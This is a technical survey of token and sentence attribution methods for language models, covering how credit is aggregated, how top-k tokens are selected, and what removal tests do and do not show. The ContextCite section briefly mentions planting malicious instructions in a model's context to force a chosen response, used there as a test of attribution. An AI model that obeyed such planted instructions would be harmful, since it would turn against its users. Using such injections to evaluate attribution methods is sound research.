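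An ablation on 100 MorehopQA questions shows a similar divide. With Perturbation on Qwen 3 8B, CAGE scored 0.186 on the removal test, where lower is better, against 0.212 without the division by totals and 0.214 when negative scores were kept as well. With attention × Integrated Gradients, the scores were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, in the same order. The paper concludes that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse, but leaving out the division slightly improved the score for attention × Integrated Gradients.

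### Does the reasoning absorb the credit?

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, argue that reasoning tokens "absorb" credit that should reach the prompt. They asked Qwen 3 8B to follow a chain of variable assignments, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced the prompt's share of the credit from 19 to 7 per cent, and the fraction of known key tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt from 26 to 9 per cent. These figures come from a single example, but they fit the expectation that the generated prefix receives more of the credit in long answers than the 29 per cent it received in Nguyen's short ones.

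Their method, FlashTrace, keeps the individual reasoning tokens instead of averaging them into sentences. It first explains the answer, which gives each prompt token and each reasoning token a score. In a second pass (a "hop"), it explains all the reasoning tokens together, weighting each by its score from the first pass. The prompt's final scores are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)}$$

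where the two *w* terms on the right are the prompt's scores from the first and second passes, and ρ₀ is the share of the first pass's credit that went to the reasoning. A token such as "Monday" would get little weight in the second pass if the answer didn't depend on it, so its source in the prompt would get little credit.

FlashTrace normally stops after one hop, whereas CAGE continues until all the credit has reached the prompt. With the weights from the egg example, one hop would give 0.05 each to P1 and P2 and 0.42 to P3, leaving 0.48 in the reasoning. The prompt sentences rank in the same order as with CAGE, but P1 and P2 look much less important.

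FlashTrace is fast because it combines the tokens of a span before it scores them. A source token's value vector in an attention head is the same for every target token, so FlashTrace adds up the attention weights first and processes the vector only once. It then measures how much shorter the combined vector of the span would be without the source token's contribution. For a span of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest competing method.

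FlashTrace is faster but somewhat less accurate than a version that traces every reasoning token separately. When Pan and colleagues compared the two on MorehopQA, the slower version scored 0.116 on the removal test (lower is better) and took 11.2 seconds, while FlashTrace scored 0.128 and took 0.72 seconds.

The evidence that the extra hop helps is weak. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no hop, 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three (lower is better). A related measure that also checks the size of the scores improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with the first hop. The paper says that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but FlashTrace's advantage over its rivals on this dataset (the best of them scored 0.146) seems to come from something else.

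Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) report in *Tokengeist* that tracing back through generated text has a much larger effect in long conversations. In their example, an airline's assistant promises a full refund from travel insurance. Direct attribution gives its highest score to the message that confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. The relevant facts are the customer's illness and an insurance field in an earlier record, and the assistant had already combined them in an intermediate message.

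Tokengeist scores whole sentences, takes the highest score in each turn of the conversation and then explains the highest-ranked turns in the same way. Across four models, it found 82 to 94 per cent of the original sources, compared with 11 to 38 per cent for direct attribution. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a removal test measures the effect on the model's probabilities, while Tang and colleagues compare their results with a map of where the information came from. Language models drew up this map and people partly checked it. Methods that keep going until they reach a user's message have a built-in advantage on such a map.

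The result of a removal test also depends on which text counts as the output. If a tester deletes P1 but keeps the reasoning and measures only the probability of "The answer is 30.", the reasoning still contains the number 36, so the test misses P1's indirect influence. Pan and colleagues measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so deleting P1 can lower that probability by making G1 less likely. A tester could measure P1's total effect on the answer by deleting P1, letting the model write new reasoning many times and counting how often it still answers 30.

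### Scoring a sentence directly

A method that masks a whole sentence needs no rule for combining its token scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in MExGen. MExGen first scores large units such as sentences, then splits a few of the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix.

Masking whole sentences first saves a lot of computation. A document of 40 sentences with 20 words each takes 800 runs of the model to mask word by word, but only 40 to mask sentence by sentence. If the user then splits three sentences into words, the second round masks 37 sentences and 60 words, which adds 97 runs for a total of 137.

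The saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. Masking one unit at a time can miss repeated information, so if two sentences state the same fact, MExGen may split neither. Two versions of MExGen reduce this risk by sometimes masking several units at once. One of them, L-SHAP, masks only nearby units together, so it could still miss a repetition several paragraphs away.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues masked the highest-ranked units, up to a fifth of the text, and measured how much the output changed, so higher scores are better. C-LIME, the other version that masks several units at once, scored higher than the SHAP library's standard text method in all five combinations of model and dataset. The largest margin was 14.7 against 10.7, and the smallest was 31.7 against 30.7. The simplest version, which masks one unit at a time, scored lower than the SHAP method in two of the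 five, so splitting important sentences does not by itself guarantee a better ranking. In the 2025 version, they also report that their explanations were more faithful than those written by language models.

The 2024 paper's survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners found no significant preference between sentence scores and the finer mixture. This result does not show which is more faithful.

Masking a sentence measures the effect of the whole sentence on the model, while averaging its token scores measures the typical score of one token. The two methods can therefore rank sentences differently, even when token effects add up. A 30-token sentence with a total effect of 3.0 has a mean of 0.1, while a five-token sentence with a total effect of 1.0 has a mean of 0.2. The mean ranks the short sentence first, although masking the long one has three times the effect.

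When the tokens interact, the sum can be wrong too. The table shows invented drops in the answer's log-probability for two sentences with two important tokens each (the mean and sum cover only those tokens):

| | Cover first token | Cover second token | Mean | Sum | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **3.0** |
| Both tokens are necessary | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** | **4.0** | 2.0 |

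Both summaries of the token scores rank the second sentence highest, but the model loses more when the first sentence is removed. The sum counts the same loss twice in the second sentence.

Integrated Gradients can match the direct measurement if the baseline blanks out only the sentence being scored. By completeness, the scores of the sentence's tokens then add up to the change that blanking it out would cause, and their mean equals that change divided by the number of tokens in the sentence. With the usual baseline, which blanks out the entire prompt, neither equality has to hold.

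None of these experiments compares averaging with direct scoring for the same base method. Occlusion would allow a fair comparison, because it can cover either a token or a sentence in the same way. For the 40-sentence document, scoring the sentences directly would add only 40 runs to the 800 that the word scores already require.

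## Keeping only the highest scores: fixed and dynamic top-k

Top-k selection keeps only the *k* highest token or sentence scores, so weak scores cannot dilute strong ones as they do in an average of all the scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) applies attribution to training documents instead of prompts. In one of its experiments, averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document, instead of all of them, raised recall of the relevant documents from 0.01 to 0.30.

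Choosing *k* is difficult. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists the fixed values that earlier researchers used, which range from 1 to 11.

### What a fixed k does

The scores below are invented occlusion scores, in nats, for the log-probability of a model's answer to the prompt "Cheap hotel in Rome not near the station." The model recommended an expensive hotel beside the station.

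| Cheap | hotel | in | Rome | not | near | the | station | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

With *k* = 2, the list of highest-scoring words contains "station" and "Rome" but not "hotel", which scores only 0.02 less than "Rome". With *k* = 5, the list also includes "the", which scores an eighth as much as "station". A reader who sees the five words without their scores cannot tell that "the" scored so much lower.

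A large *k* also makes attribution methods appear to agree. To compare two methods, Kamp and colleagues look at every token that at least one of them selected. A token counts as 1 if both selected it and 0.5 if only one did, and the agreement is the average. For two lists of *k* tokens that have *a* tokens in common, this works out as

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{k}{2k - a}$$

Agreement is therefore 0.5 for lists that share no tokens and 1 for identical lists. In a sentence of 21 tokens, the average length in their data, two random rankings would score about 0.55 with *k* = 4 and 0.68 with *k* = 11. With *k* = 20, they could not score below 0.95, because the lists must share at least 19 tokens. Any overlap figure, such as the 0.56 for the top five tokens in the Attribution Contract experiments, is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the input.

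### Choosing k from the shape of the scores

Kamp and colleagues let the scores determine how many tokens to show. Their rule keeps each token that scores higher than both of its neighbours in the sentence and higher than the average score. The idea comes from methods for detecting events in time series, which count a run of high values as one event.

In the hotel example, the average is 0.11 and the rule selects the tokens "hotel", "Rome", "near" and "station". The rule needs no absolute cut-off, which is useful because scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer. However, it cannot select two adjacent tokens. If a film review contains "not good" and the model relied on both words, the rule selects at most one of them.

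They tested the rule on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had highlighted the words that justified the correct label, an average of about four per pair. They used six attribution methods to explain the decisions of DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify the pairs. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP, which perturbs the input, and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

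The dynamic lists mainly improved how well two methods, gradients multiplied by embeddings and Integrated Gradients, agreed with the others. Agreement for gradients multiplied by embeddings was 0.10 higher than with fixed lists of one token, but only 0.02 higher than with fixed lists of four. For Integrated Gradients, the gain was at most 0.04. Neither method gained anything over fixed lists of more than five tokens.

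Gains this small could come from the length of the lists alone. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, checked this by shuffling each method's scores and applying the rule again. For Integrated Gradients, the original lists had an agreement of 0.60 with the shuffled ones, but only 0.58 to 0.59 with other methods' lists. The test is slightly too strict, because shuffled scores produce lists about as long as the originals, while most other methods produce shorter ones. Still, it leaves little evidence that the 2023 rule brought Integrated Gradients closer to the other methods.

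Part of the problem was that the rule made no adjustment for negative scores. In the hotel example, "near" is a peak only because "not", just before it, has a strongly negative score. Negative scores also lower the average that a peak has to exceed. The 2024 paper therefore proposes comparing each peak with the average of the positive scores alone. In the example, that average is 0.29, so "near" is no longer selected. On e-SNLI, this change reduced the average length of the Integrated Gradients list from 7.3 tokens to 3.5, and all six methods then did better than the shuffled scores.

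The follow-up also found that methods often select different words from the same phrase. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", plain gradients selected the noun 99 per cent of the time, and in about half of those cases gradients multiplied by embeddings selected the article. Counting phrases instead of tokens raised the average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69.

Both papers study a classifier that gives one label per input, and both measure agreement between methods rather than faithfulness, so several methods can agree and still be wrong about the model. With a language model, the rule could select tokens separately for each output token or once for the whole answer, and the two approaches could give different lists.

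### Positive scores, magnitudes and shares

"Most important tokens" can mean the tokens with the largest positive scores, those with the largest magnitudes, or the smallest set that accounts for a given share of the total magnitude. For the hotel prompt, these three definitions give different lists. The last column assumes that the tokens' effects are additive.

| Selection | Tokens | Drop in log-probability when all are covered |
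|---|---|---|
| Three largest positive scores | station, Rome, hotel | 1.58 |
| Three largest magnitudes | station, not, Rome | 0.50 |
| Smallest set with 80% of total magnitude | station, not, Rome, hotel, Cheap | 0.58 |

The word "not" made the model less likely to recommend a hotel by the station, and covering it would double that answer's probability. But if a caption listed "station", "not" and "Rome" as the words that drove the recommendation, a reader would conclude that "not" led the model to choose that hotel. A developer who believed the caption might rewrite the instruction, thinking the model had misunderstood it, when the instruction was working but other words outweighed it.

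The list of positive scores avoids this mistake, but it leaves out "not", so the developer never learns that the instruction had any effect. A better explanation would show supporting and opposing tokens in separate lists. This is impossible with the norms that Inseq uses by default for gradient methods, because norms have no sign.

Selection by share adapts to the scores, but a large number of weak scores can make the list much longer. If the hotel prompt had 200 more tokens with scores of 0.01 each, the total magnitude would rise from 3.00 to 5.00, and reaching 80 per cent of it would take 109 tokens instead of five. The length of the list also depends on the attribution method. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that SHAP and Integrated Gradients concentrate their scores on fewer tokens than the other two methods it compares.

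Another option is to show every token that scores above some fraction of the highest score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a fifth of the highest score in its illustrations. For one answer about two magazines, this cut-off left one short passage for the paper's method and more than twenty for a competing method.

### Redundant and jointly necessary tokens

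All these selections rank tokens by their individual scores, but the highest-scoring tokens may not be the set with the largest combined effect. Suppose a prompt asks for a brief note about Ada Lund and mentions twice that she lives in Oslo. The model needs only one mention to name the city, so covering one lowers the log-probability of the note by 0.1, while covering both lowers it by 3.0. Other details in the note depend on her full name, so covering "Ada", "Lund" or both lowers the log-probability by 2.0. Covering "brief" lowers it by 0.5, whatever else is covered. Keeping the two highest scores would therefore select "Ada" and "Lund", although covering both mentions of Oslo has a larger effect.

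| Tokens covered | Sum of individual scores | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" and "Lund" | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| "Ada" and "brief" | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both mentions of "Oslo" | 0.2 | 3.0 |

A top-two list would contain "Ada" and "Lund" because both their scores include the same loss, even though this pair has the smallest actual effect in the table.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, search for the set of *k* tokens whose joint removal makes the original answer least likely. (A later version of the paper calls the method JoPA.) Their example of redundancy is a prompt that asks for a story about a doctor and his patient, where the model can infer either noun from the other. The search works as follows:

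1. Compute a gradient for each prompt token and start with the *k* tokens whose gradients have the largest magnitudes.
2. Choose one token inside the set and one outside it, at random but with probabilities that depend on the gradients.
3. Swap the two tokens, mask the new set and measure the probability of the original answer.
4. Keep the swap if the probability falls, and repeat.

The search can still miss redundant tokens because it changes only one token at a time. Suppose it starts with "Ada" and "Lund", which give a drop of 2.0. If it replaces "Lund" with one mention of "Oslo", the drop rises to 2.1, and replacing "Ada" with the other mention of "Oslo" then raises it to 3.0. But if it replaces "Lund" with "brief" first, the drop rises to 2.5 and no single swap can improve it.

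Chang and colleagues compared the methods by masking three tokens in each of about 110 prompts per dataset. The table shows the original answer's probability after masking divided by its probability before, so lower is better. The method labelled Captum removes one token at a time.

| Model and dataset | Random tokens | Captum | Integrated Gradients | XPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.726 | **0.549** |
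| Llama 2, news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.817 | **0.604** |
| Llama 2, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.836 | **0.710** |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.835 | **0.589** |
| Vicuna, news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.821 | **0.317** |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.941 | **0.783** |

XPrompt did best in every row, but its search minimises the same probability that the test measures. A more independent test let the model write a new answer to the masked prompt and compared the new answer's meaning with the original's. XPrompt changed the meaning most in every case, though sometimes by a small margin. On the counselling data with Vicuna, the similarity was 0.620 for XPrompt and 0.627 for Captum.

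Even a perfect search can leave out a necessary token. In the Oslo example, the best set of three contains both mentions of "Oslo" and only one of the names, because covering the second name adds nothing. A reader could wrongly conclude that the missing name did not matter.

### Scoring what each part adds to the rest

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, February 2026) addresses the opposite error, giving too much credit to repeated text. It proposes RISE, which scores whole parts of a prompt, such as instructions and retrieved passages, by the information each part provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides (its conditional mutual information). RISE then divides each score by the total of all the scores.

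This prevents repetition from increasing a part's score, but it can also remove all credit from information that the model used. The paper proves that if a prompt contains two exact copies of a part, both score zero. For example, if two identical sentences name Oslo and a separate instruction asks for brevity, RISE gives the instruction all the credit. The paper's own analogy says that when two people give the same directions, a good explanation should mainly credit the first, but the formula would credit neither.

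The experiments do not clearly show that RISE is better than simpler methods. One measure captures how much repeated text splits or inflates the credit, with lower scores being better. On SQuAD questions, RISE scored 0.50, which is better than removing one part at a time (0.73) but worse than attention weights (0.29). An appendix reports 0.06 to 0.10 for RISE on a measure with the same name, and the paper does not explain the difference.

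In another test, on 30 examples with GPT-2, RISE and one-at-a-time removal gave identical results on both measures. This is not very surprising, because removing one part from a complete prompt also measures what that part adds to the rest.

The two methods did differ on a prompt with a system instruction, three context passages and a question. One-at-a-time removal gave the question 92 per cent of the credit, while a light version of RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues see this as a success for RISE, because the question is needed for any answer but does not contain the evidence. RISE's result is therefore more useful for finding evidence, but the answer still depended on the question.

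### ContextCite's random removals

Removing several parts at random can reveal redundancy that one-at-a-time removal misses. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains a statement by the sentences (or other "sources") in the context the user supplied. It repeatedly deletes about half of the sources at random, keeps the question, and records the probability of the original statement. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logit scale, from which sources are present, and uses each source's weight as its score. As in AttriCoT, a penalty sets many weights to zero, which suits cases where only a few sources matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of random deletion were enough.

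If each token in the Oslo example is a source, one mention of "Oslo" will already be missing about half the time when the other is deleted to test it. Each mention's weight would then be the average of 0.1 and 2.9, or 1.5, if there is no penalty and the target is log-probabilities. Each name would get 1.0 and "brief" 0.5, so a top-two list would correctly contain both mentions of "Oslo".

This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. If the prompt mentioned Oslo five times and any one mention were enough, each mention would matter only when the other four were missing, which happens in one deletion out of 16. Its weight would be about 0.19, below that of "brief".

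ContextCite's evaluation uses two measures. The first is the top-*k* log-probability drop:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{-k})$$

Here *x*₋ₖ is the prompt without the *k* highest-scoring sources. By definition, one-at-a-time removal gives the best possible result for *k* = 1, but it can fail for larger *k*, as the Oslo example shows.

The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the scores, not only the highest. The tester deletes random sets of sources and predicts the effect of each deletion by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. The result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the output's actual probabilities after the deletions. If one-at-a-time scores gave both mentions of "Oslo" 0.1, this measure would penalise those scores whenever a deletion removed both mentions.

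Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with *k* set to 1, 3 and 5. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and one-at-a-time removal. They also planted malicious instructions in the context that made the model give a response they had chosen. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. This second test is stronger evidence in one respect, because the researchers knew what had caused the response.

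Comparisons with annotated evidence are less decisive and can depend on *k*. On 1,000 questions, *TokenShapley* (2025) found that its own method did about as well as ContextCite for lists of fewer than five sources and better for longer ones. At *k* = 5, however, the difference was small, with F1 scores of 0.417 for TokenShapley and 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 deletions. ContextCite scored 0.329 with eight deletions, so the number of deletions affected the score much more than the choice of method.

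### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs at least 32 runs of the model for each statement. The attention-based method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, called AT2, pays most of its cost in advance. For each attention head, it averages the attention that a source token receives over the output tokens, then adds up these averages over the tokens of the source. It multiplies each head's total by a learned coefficient and sums the results:

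$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i \in s} a^{h}_{ij}$$

Here *s* is the source, *Y* is the output, *a* is head *h*'s attention to source token *i* when the model generates output token *j*, and θ is the head's coefficient. Training sets the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random removals. It uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

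The team measured the top-five drop and the linear datamodeling score on 400 examples per dataset. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals, and consistently better than gradients or a plain average over all heads. The plain average did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while a head with a large coefficient in AT2 focused on relevant parts of the report. The plain average's faults therefore came at least partly from weighting all heads equally.

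### The limits of removal tests

A large top-*k* drop shows that the selected sources mattered together, but not that the rest were unimportant. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) also masks the lowest-ranked tokens, which should have little effect if the ranking is good. This is a useful check for redundancy. For example, one-at-a-time scores would rank both mentions of "Oslo" at the bottom, but masking them together would lower the log-probability by 3.0.

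Removing tokens can also make the answer less likely by damaging the text. In Chang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, masking three random tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 16 per cent on the instruction dataset and by 4 per cent on the counselling dataset. Removing the tokens an explanation selects should therefore lower the probability clearly more than removing the same number of random tokens. This comparison is still imperfect, because losing three nouns may damage a sentence more than losing three random tokens, some of which are articles or punctuation.

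Researchers remove text in different ways to limit this damage. ContextCite deletes whole sentences, which keeps the remaining sentences intact but can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. AT2 leaves the text in place and blocks the model's attention to the source. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) computes its scores by replacing tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, another language model, so that the text stays fairly natural. However, a replacement may restore the missing information if RoBERTa predicts the original word.

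A ranking can do well with one kind of removal and badly with another. ContextCite and AT2 learn their scores from the same kind of removal later used to test them, which gives them an advantage over gradients and attention weights. Testing them with a different kind would show how much of their lead comes from this advantage.

Zhao and Shan avoid choosing *k* in their tests. They set random components of each token's embedding to zero, with a probability equal to the token's score, so tokens with higher scores lose more. But if the scores of 50 tokens add up to one, the average token loses only 2 per cent of its components. The test may then change the input too little to separate good rankings from bad ones.

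Most removal tests also measure the probability of one exact wording. If the model would write "the Norwegian capital" instead of "Oslo" after a removal, the original wording becomes less likely even though the meaning is the same. Chang and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the model write a new answer and comparing its meaning with that of the original.

A source can influence a statement without supporting it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, removing that sentence makes the claim less likely, so the sentence correctly ranks high. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues check answers by giving the model only the top-ranked sources and asking whether the statement follows from them. On two question-answering datasets, Llama 3 8B was substantially better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones with only these sources than with the whole context.

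## Naming tokens and grouping pairs: retrieval-augmented captioning

A list of top tokens usually identifies them by their text, but the same text can occur several times in a prompt. If "the" occurs eight times with a score of 0.05 each, and "France" occurs once with a score of 0.30, a list with one entry per position ranks "France" first. Software that adds up the scores of identical tokens ranks "the" first, with a total of 0.40.

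The sum is correct if the effects add up: covering all eight occurrences of "the" then lowers the log-probability by 0.40, more than covering "France" does. However, a reader who sees "the: 0.40" above "France: 0.30" will probably assume that each score belongs to one token. Averaging gives "the" 0.05 but, as with word pieces, can hide one strong score. A second "France" with a score of zero would halve the average for "France" to 0.15. If the occurrences repeat the same information, as the two mentions of Oslo did, neither the sum nor the mean shows their combined effect.

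### Captum's dictionary keeps one score per name

Captum can return a prompt's sequence scores as a dictionary keyed by each token's text. The code adds the scores in token order, and a Python dictionary holds only one value per key, so when a token occurs again, its new score replaces the old one without a warning.

Take the prompt "Name a town in France. Do not name the capital of France." and suppose that the first "France" scores 0.90 and the second −0.20. There are four ways to give the two tokens a single score:

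| Rule | Score for "France" |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.35 |
| Largest magnitude | 0.90 |
| Last occurrence (Captum's dictionary) | −0.20 |

A user of the dictionary would conclude that "France" counted against the answer. The order of the entries makes this worse. Python keeps a key in its original place when its value changes, so the −0.20 appears between "in" and the full stop, where the first "France" was.

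With one token per word or punctuation mark, this prompt has 14 tokens but its dictionary has only 12 entries, since the first full stop's score is lost too. The dictionary's values would not sum to the total of the sequence scores. A long prompt that keeps repeating a name would lose more scores.

Only the dictionary has this fault. Captum's array of scores and its plots keep one entry per position, and Captum's tutorial uses the array. A user can detect the problem by comparing the number of dictionary entries with the number of prompt tokens. The installed version is worth checking because Captum's documentation describes a result class with different arguments from the code above. The plots label both tokens "France", so a caption that copies these labels should also give each token's position.

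### One score for a word across many texts

Researchers deliberately merge occurrences across many texts to learn what a model generally relies on. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, did this for a BERT model that predicts from a transcript whether the speaker has dementia. The speakers in the 48 test transcripts described the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene used in cognitive tests. The model fills in a masked word in a sentence about the speaker's diagnosis, and the researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain the probability of dementia.

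They trained the model five times with different random seeds and averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences, once with their signs and once as absolute values. They included only words that occurred at least ten times and in an average of at least five transcripts. The table shows five of the 163 words that qualified. The last column is the signed mean multiplied by the number of occurrences in one set of transcripts.

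| Word | Occurrences | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reach" | 11 | 0.254 | 0.337 | 2.8 |
| "out" | 48 | 0.183 | 0.234 | 8.8 |
| "cookies" | 30 | 0.113 | 0.298 | 3.4 |
| "okay" | 12 | −0.518 | 0.578 | −6.2 |
| "uh" | 127 | −0.078 | 0.117 | −9.8 |

By mean, "okay" opposes a dementia prediction far more strongly than "uh". By sum, "uh" comes first because speakers say it so often.

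With both the signed and absolute means, a reader can work out how far a word's positive and negative scores offset each other. For "cookies", positive scores contribute (0.298 + 0.113) / 2 = 0.206 per occurrence and negative scores 0.093, so nearly a third of the word's total magnitude points away from dementia. The signed mean also varied between the five models, and its standard deviation, 0.19, was larger than the mean. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde applied a second attribution method, Partition SHAP, to one of the models, the signed mean for "cookies" was negative. Of the 20 words with the strongest signed means under Integrated Gradients, only 11 had the same sign under both methods, where about 10 would be expected by chance.

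The averages also depend on what counts as one word. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ignore capital letters but treat different forms of a word as separate words. Under Partition SHAP, "reach" averages 0.028 over 11 occurrences and "reaching" averages −0.013 over 19. Merging the two forms would give a mean of about 0.002, and the word, which now has one form on the positive list and another on the negative list, would disappear from the explanation.

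They conclude that the top words mostly come from the picture, general conversation and transcription conventions. The lists alone can't show whether the model favours such words, because any description of the picture would consist largely of them. Removal tests also gave little support to the scores. Masking the 20% of tokens with the most positive scores lowered the predicted probability of dementia by only 0.006. In an insertion test, restoring those tokens should have raised the probability but lowered it by 0.035. As the paper defines them, the two tests would give identical results, so the insertion test presumably starts with more of the transcript masked. Two ordinary BERT classifiers passed the insertion test, with increases of about 0.08.

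Rare words cause a different problem. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, trained a small network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each word, they counted how often it was among a review's five highest-scoring tokens, subtracted how often it was among the five lowest, and divided by its number of occurrences:

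$$S(w) = \frac{N_{\text{top}}(w) - N_{\text{bottom}}(w)}{\text{freq}(w)}$$

A word that occurs once and reaches the top five gets the maximum score of 1, while "excellent", which reaches it repeatedly, gets 0.89. Rare words, such as the name "Gollum" in a very favourable review, therefore ranked high in the raw results. Some of these high scores would occur by chance. In a review of 200 tokens, a random token has a 2.5 per cent chance of being in the top five, so among 1,000 words that occur only once, about 25 would get a perfect score. A word that occurs 20 times has practically no chance of getting a perfect score at random, so Oliva and Lago-Fernández removed words with fewer than 20 occurrences.

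They also justify the filter by saying that the network may have learned during training to treat "Gollum" as a sign of a good review. If so, the high score was faithful, and the filter hides a real fault in the model. Replacing "Gollum" in the review and running the network again would help tell the two cases apart.

Even after filtering, the top word under Integrated Gradients was "7", with a score of 1.0, ahead of "enjoyable" and "excellent". "7" has no sentiment in a list of words that people associate with emotions. But reviewers often give marks out of ten, so the network may be using a good clue that looks like noise out of context.

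### Grouping token pairs: the SmallCap study

A class label is more informative than a name because it specifies the kind of connection a score represents. *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains an early example, the label "copying". The paper studies SmallCap, a model that captions photographs using a prompt that includes retrieved captions of similar photographs. In one example, three of the four retrieved captions contained "elephant", and the model wrote "elephant" in a caption that did not match the photograph.

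Li and colleagues suspected that the model follows "majority tokens", which they define as tokens that appear in more than half of the retrieved captions. They left out common words such as "the" and "on". They then gave the model three captions per photograph in two mixtures:

- With two relevant captions and one from a random photograph, majority tokens appeared in the model's caption 86.47 per cent of the time.
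- With one relevant caption and two from a random photograph, they appeared 20.84 per cent of the time.

For the second mixture, they used Integrated Gradients to score every pair of a retrieved token and a generated token. They averaged both the signed scores and their magnitudes, and compared majority tokens with all other retrieved tokens. Majority tokens scored higher, especially for generated tokens that also occurred in the retrieved captions. The paper says high scores on the same tokens "may indicate copying".

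The grouping is too loose for that reading. A generated "elephant" counts as occurring in the retrieved captions if any of them contains the word, but the average also includes its pairs with other tokens. Suppose "elephant" and "grass" each appear in two captions. The generated "elephant" then forms four pairs with these majority tokens, and only two of them match. The other two link "grass" to "elephant", which could be an ordinary association between words. Averaging only identical pairs would test the reading more directly.

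The comparison group is also a problem, because common words such as "a" and "on" cannot be majority tokens and so presumably fall into the group of "all other tokens". Nouns may get higher scores than these words whether or not most captions contain them. Comparing majority nouns with nouns that appear in only one caption would separate the effect of appearing in most captions from the effect of being a noun.

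### How often would the words match anyway?

A generated caption would share many words with the retrieved captions even if the model ignored them, because the retrieved captions come from similar photographs. Captions of elephant photographs, for example, tend to include the word "elephant". To measure copying, one therefore needs to know how often the words would match without it (the base rate).

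Li and colleagues provide one for relevant captions by checking how often majority tokens appear in the reference captions, which people wrote without seeing the retrieved captions. The table also includes a version of SmallCap that the researchers trained on captions sampled at random from the seven most relevant.

| Retrieved captions | Reference captions | SmallCap | SmallCap, sampled training |
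|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 91.0% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

Most of the overlap can therefore be explained without copying. SmallCap's overlap is only six to eight percentage points higher than that of the reference captions. This gap could understate the model's tendency to copy if a match with any of several reference captions counts, since the model writes only one caption per photograph.

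In the first mixture only two captions were relevant, so a majority token was usually a word that both of them contained. The closest base rate for that mixture's 86.47 per cent is therefore 74.7 per cent, which leaves a gap of about 12 points. The similarity between 86.47 per cent and the 86.5 per cent in the table does not show that there was no copying.

The 20.84 per cent from the second mixture should be compared with its own base rate. Li and colleagues kept words such as "man" and "two" as possible majority tokens because they carry meaning, but these words would fit many photographs. If two irrelevant captions mention a man and the photograph also shows one, the model may have written "man" even without those captions. One could measure such coincidences by having the model caption the same photographs without the irrelevant captions and counting the same words. If the words still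 appeared 8 per cent of the time, the irrelevant captions would account for about 13 percentage points.

Groups of different sizes need a base rate as well. Li and colleagues divided the text into five segments, such as the start-of-text marker and the retrieved captions, and counted which segment contained the token with the most attention. In the first layers, many attention heads favoured the retrieved captions or the generated text. Four captions of ten tokens would make up about 85 per cent of SmallCap's short prompt, so even random attention would usually peak there. The start marker is a single token, and its prominence after the second layer is much harder to explain by chance. (It is probably an attention sink.)

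The model plausibly learned to copy majority tokens because, with three retrieved captions, these tokens also appeared in the correct caption in 97.5 per cent of training examples. Training on sampled captions made the model more robust. With one random caption, its score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to the reference captions, rose from 73.2 to 98.9, but with four random captions it rose only from 70.1 to 73.1.

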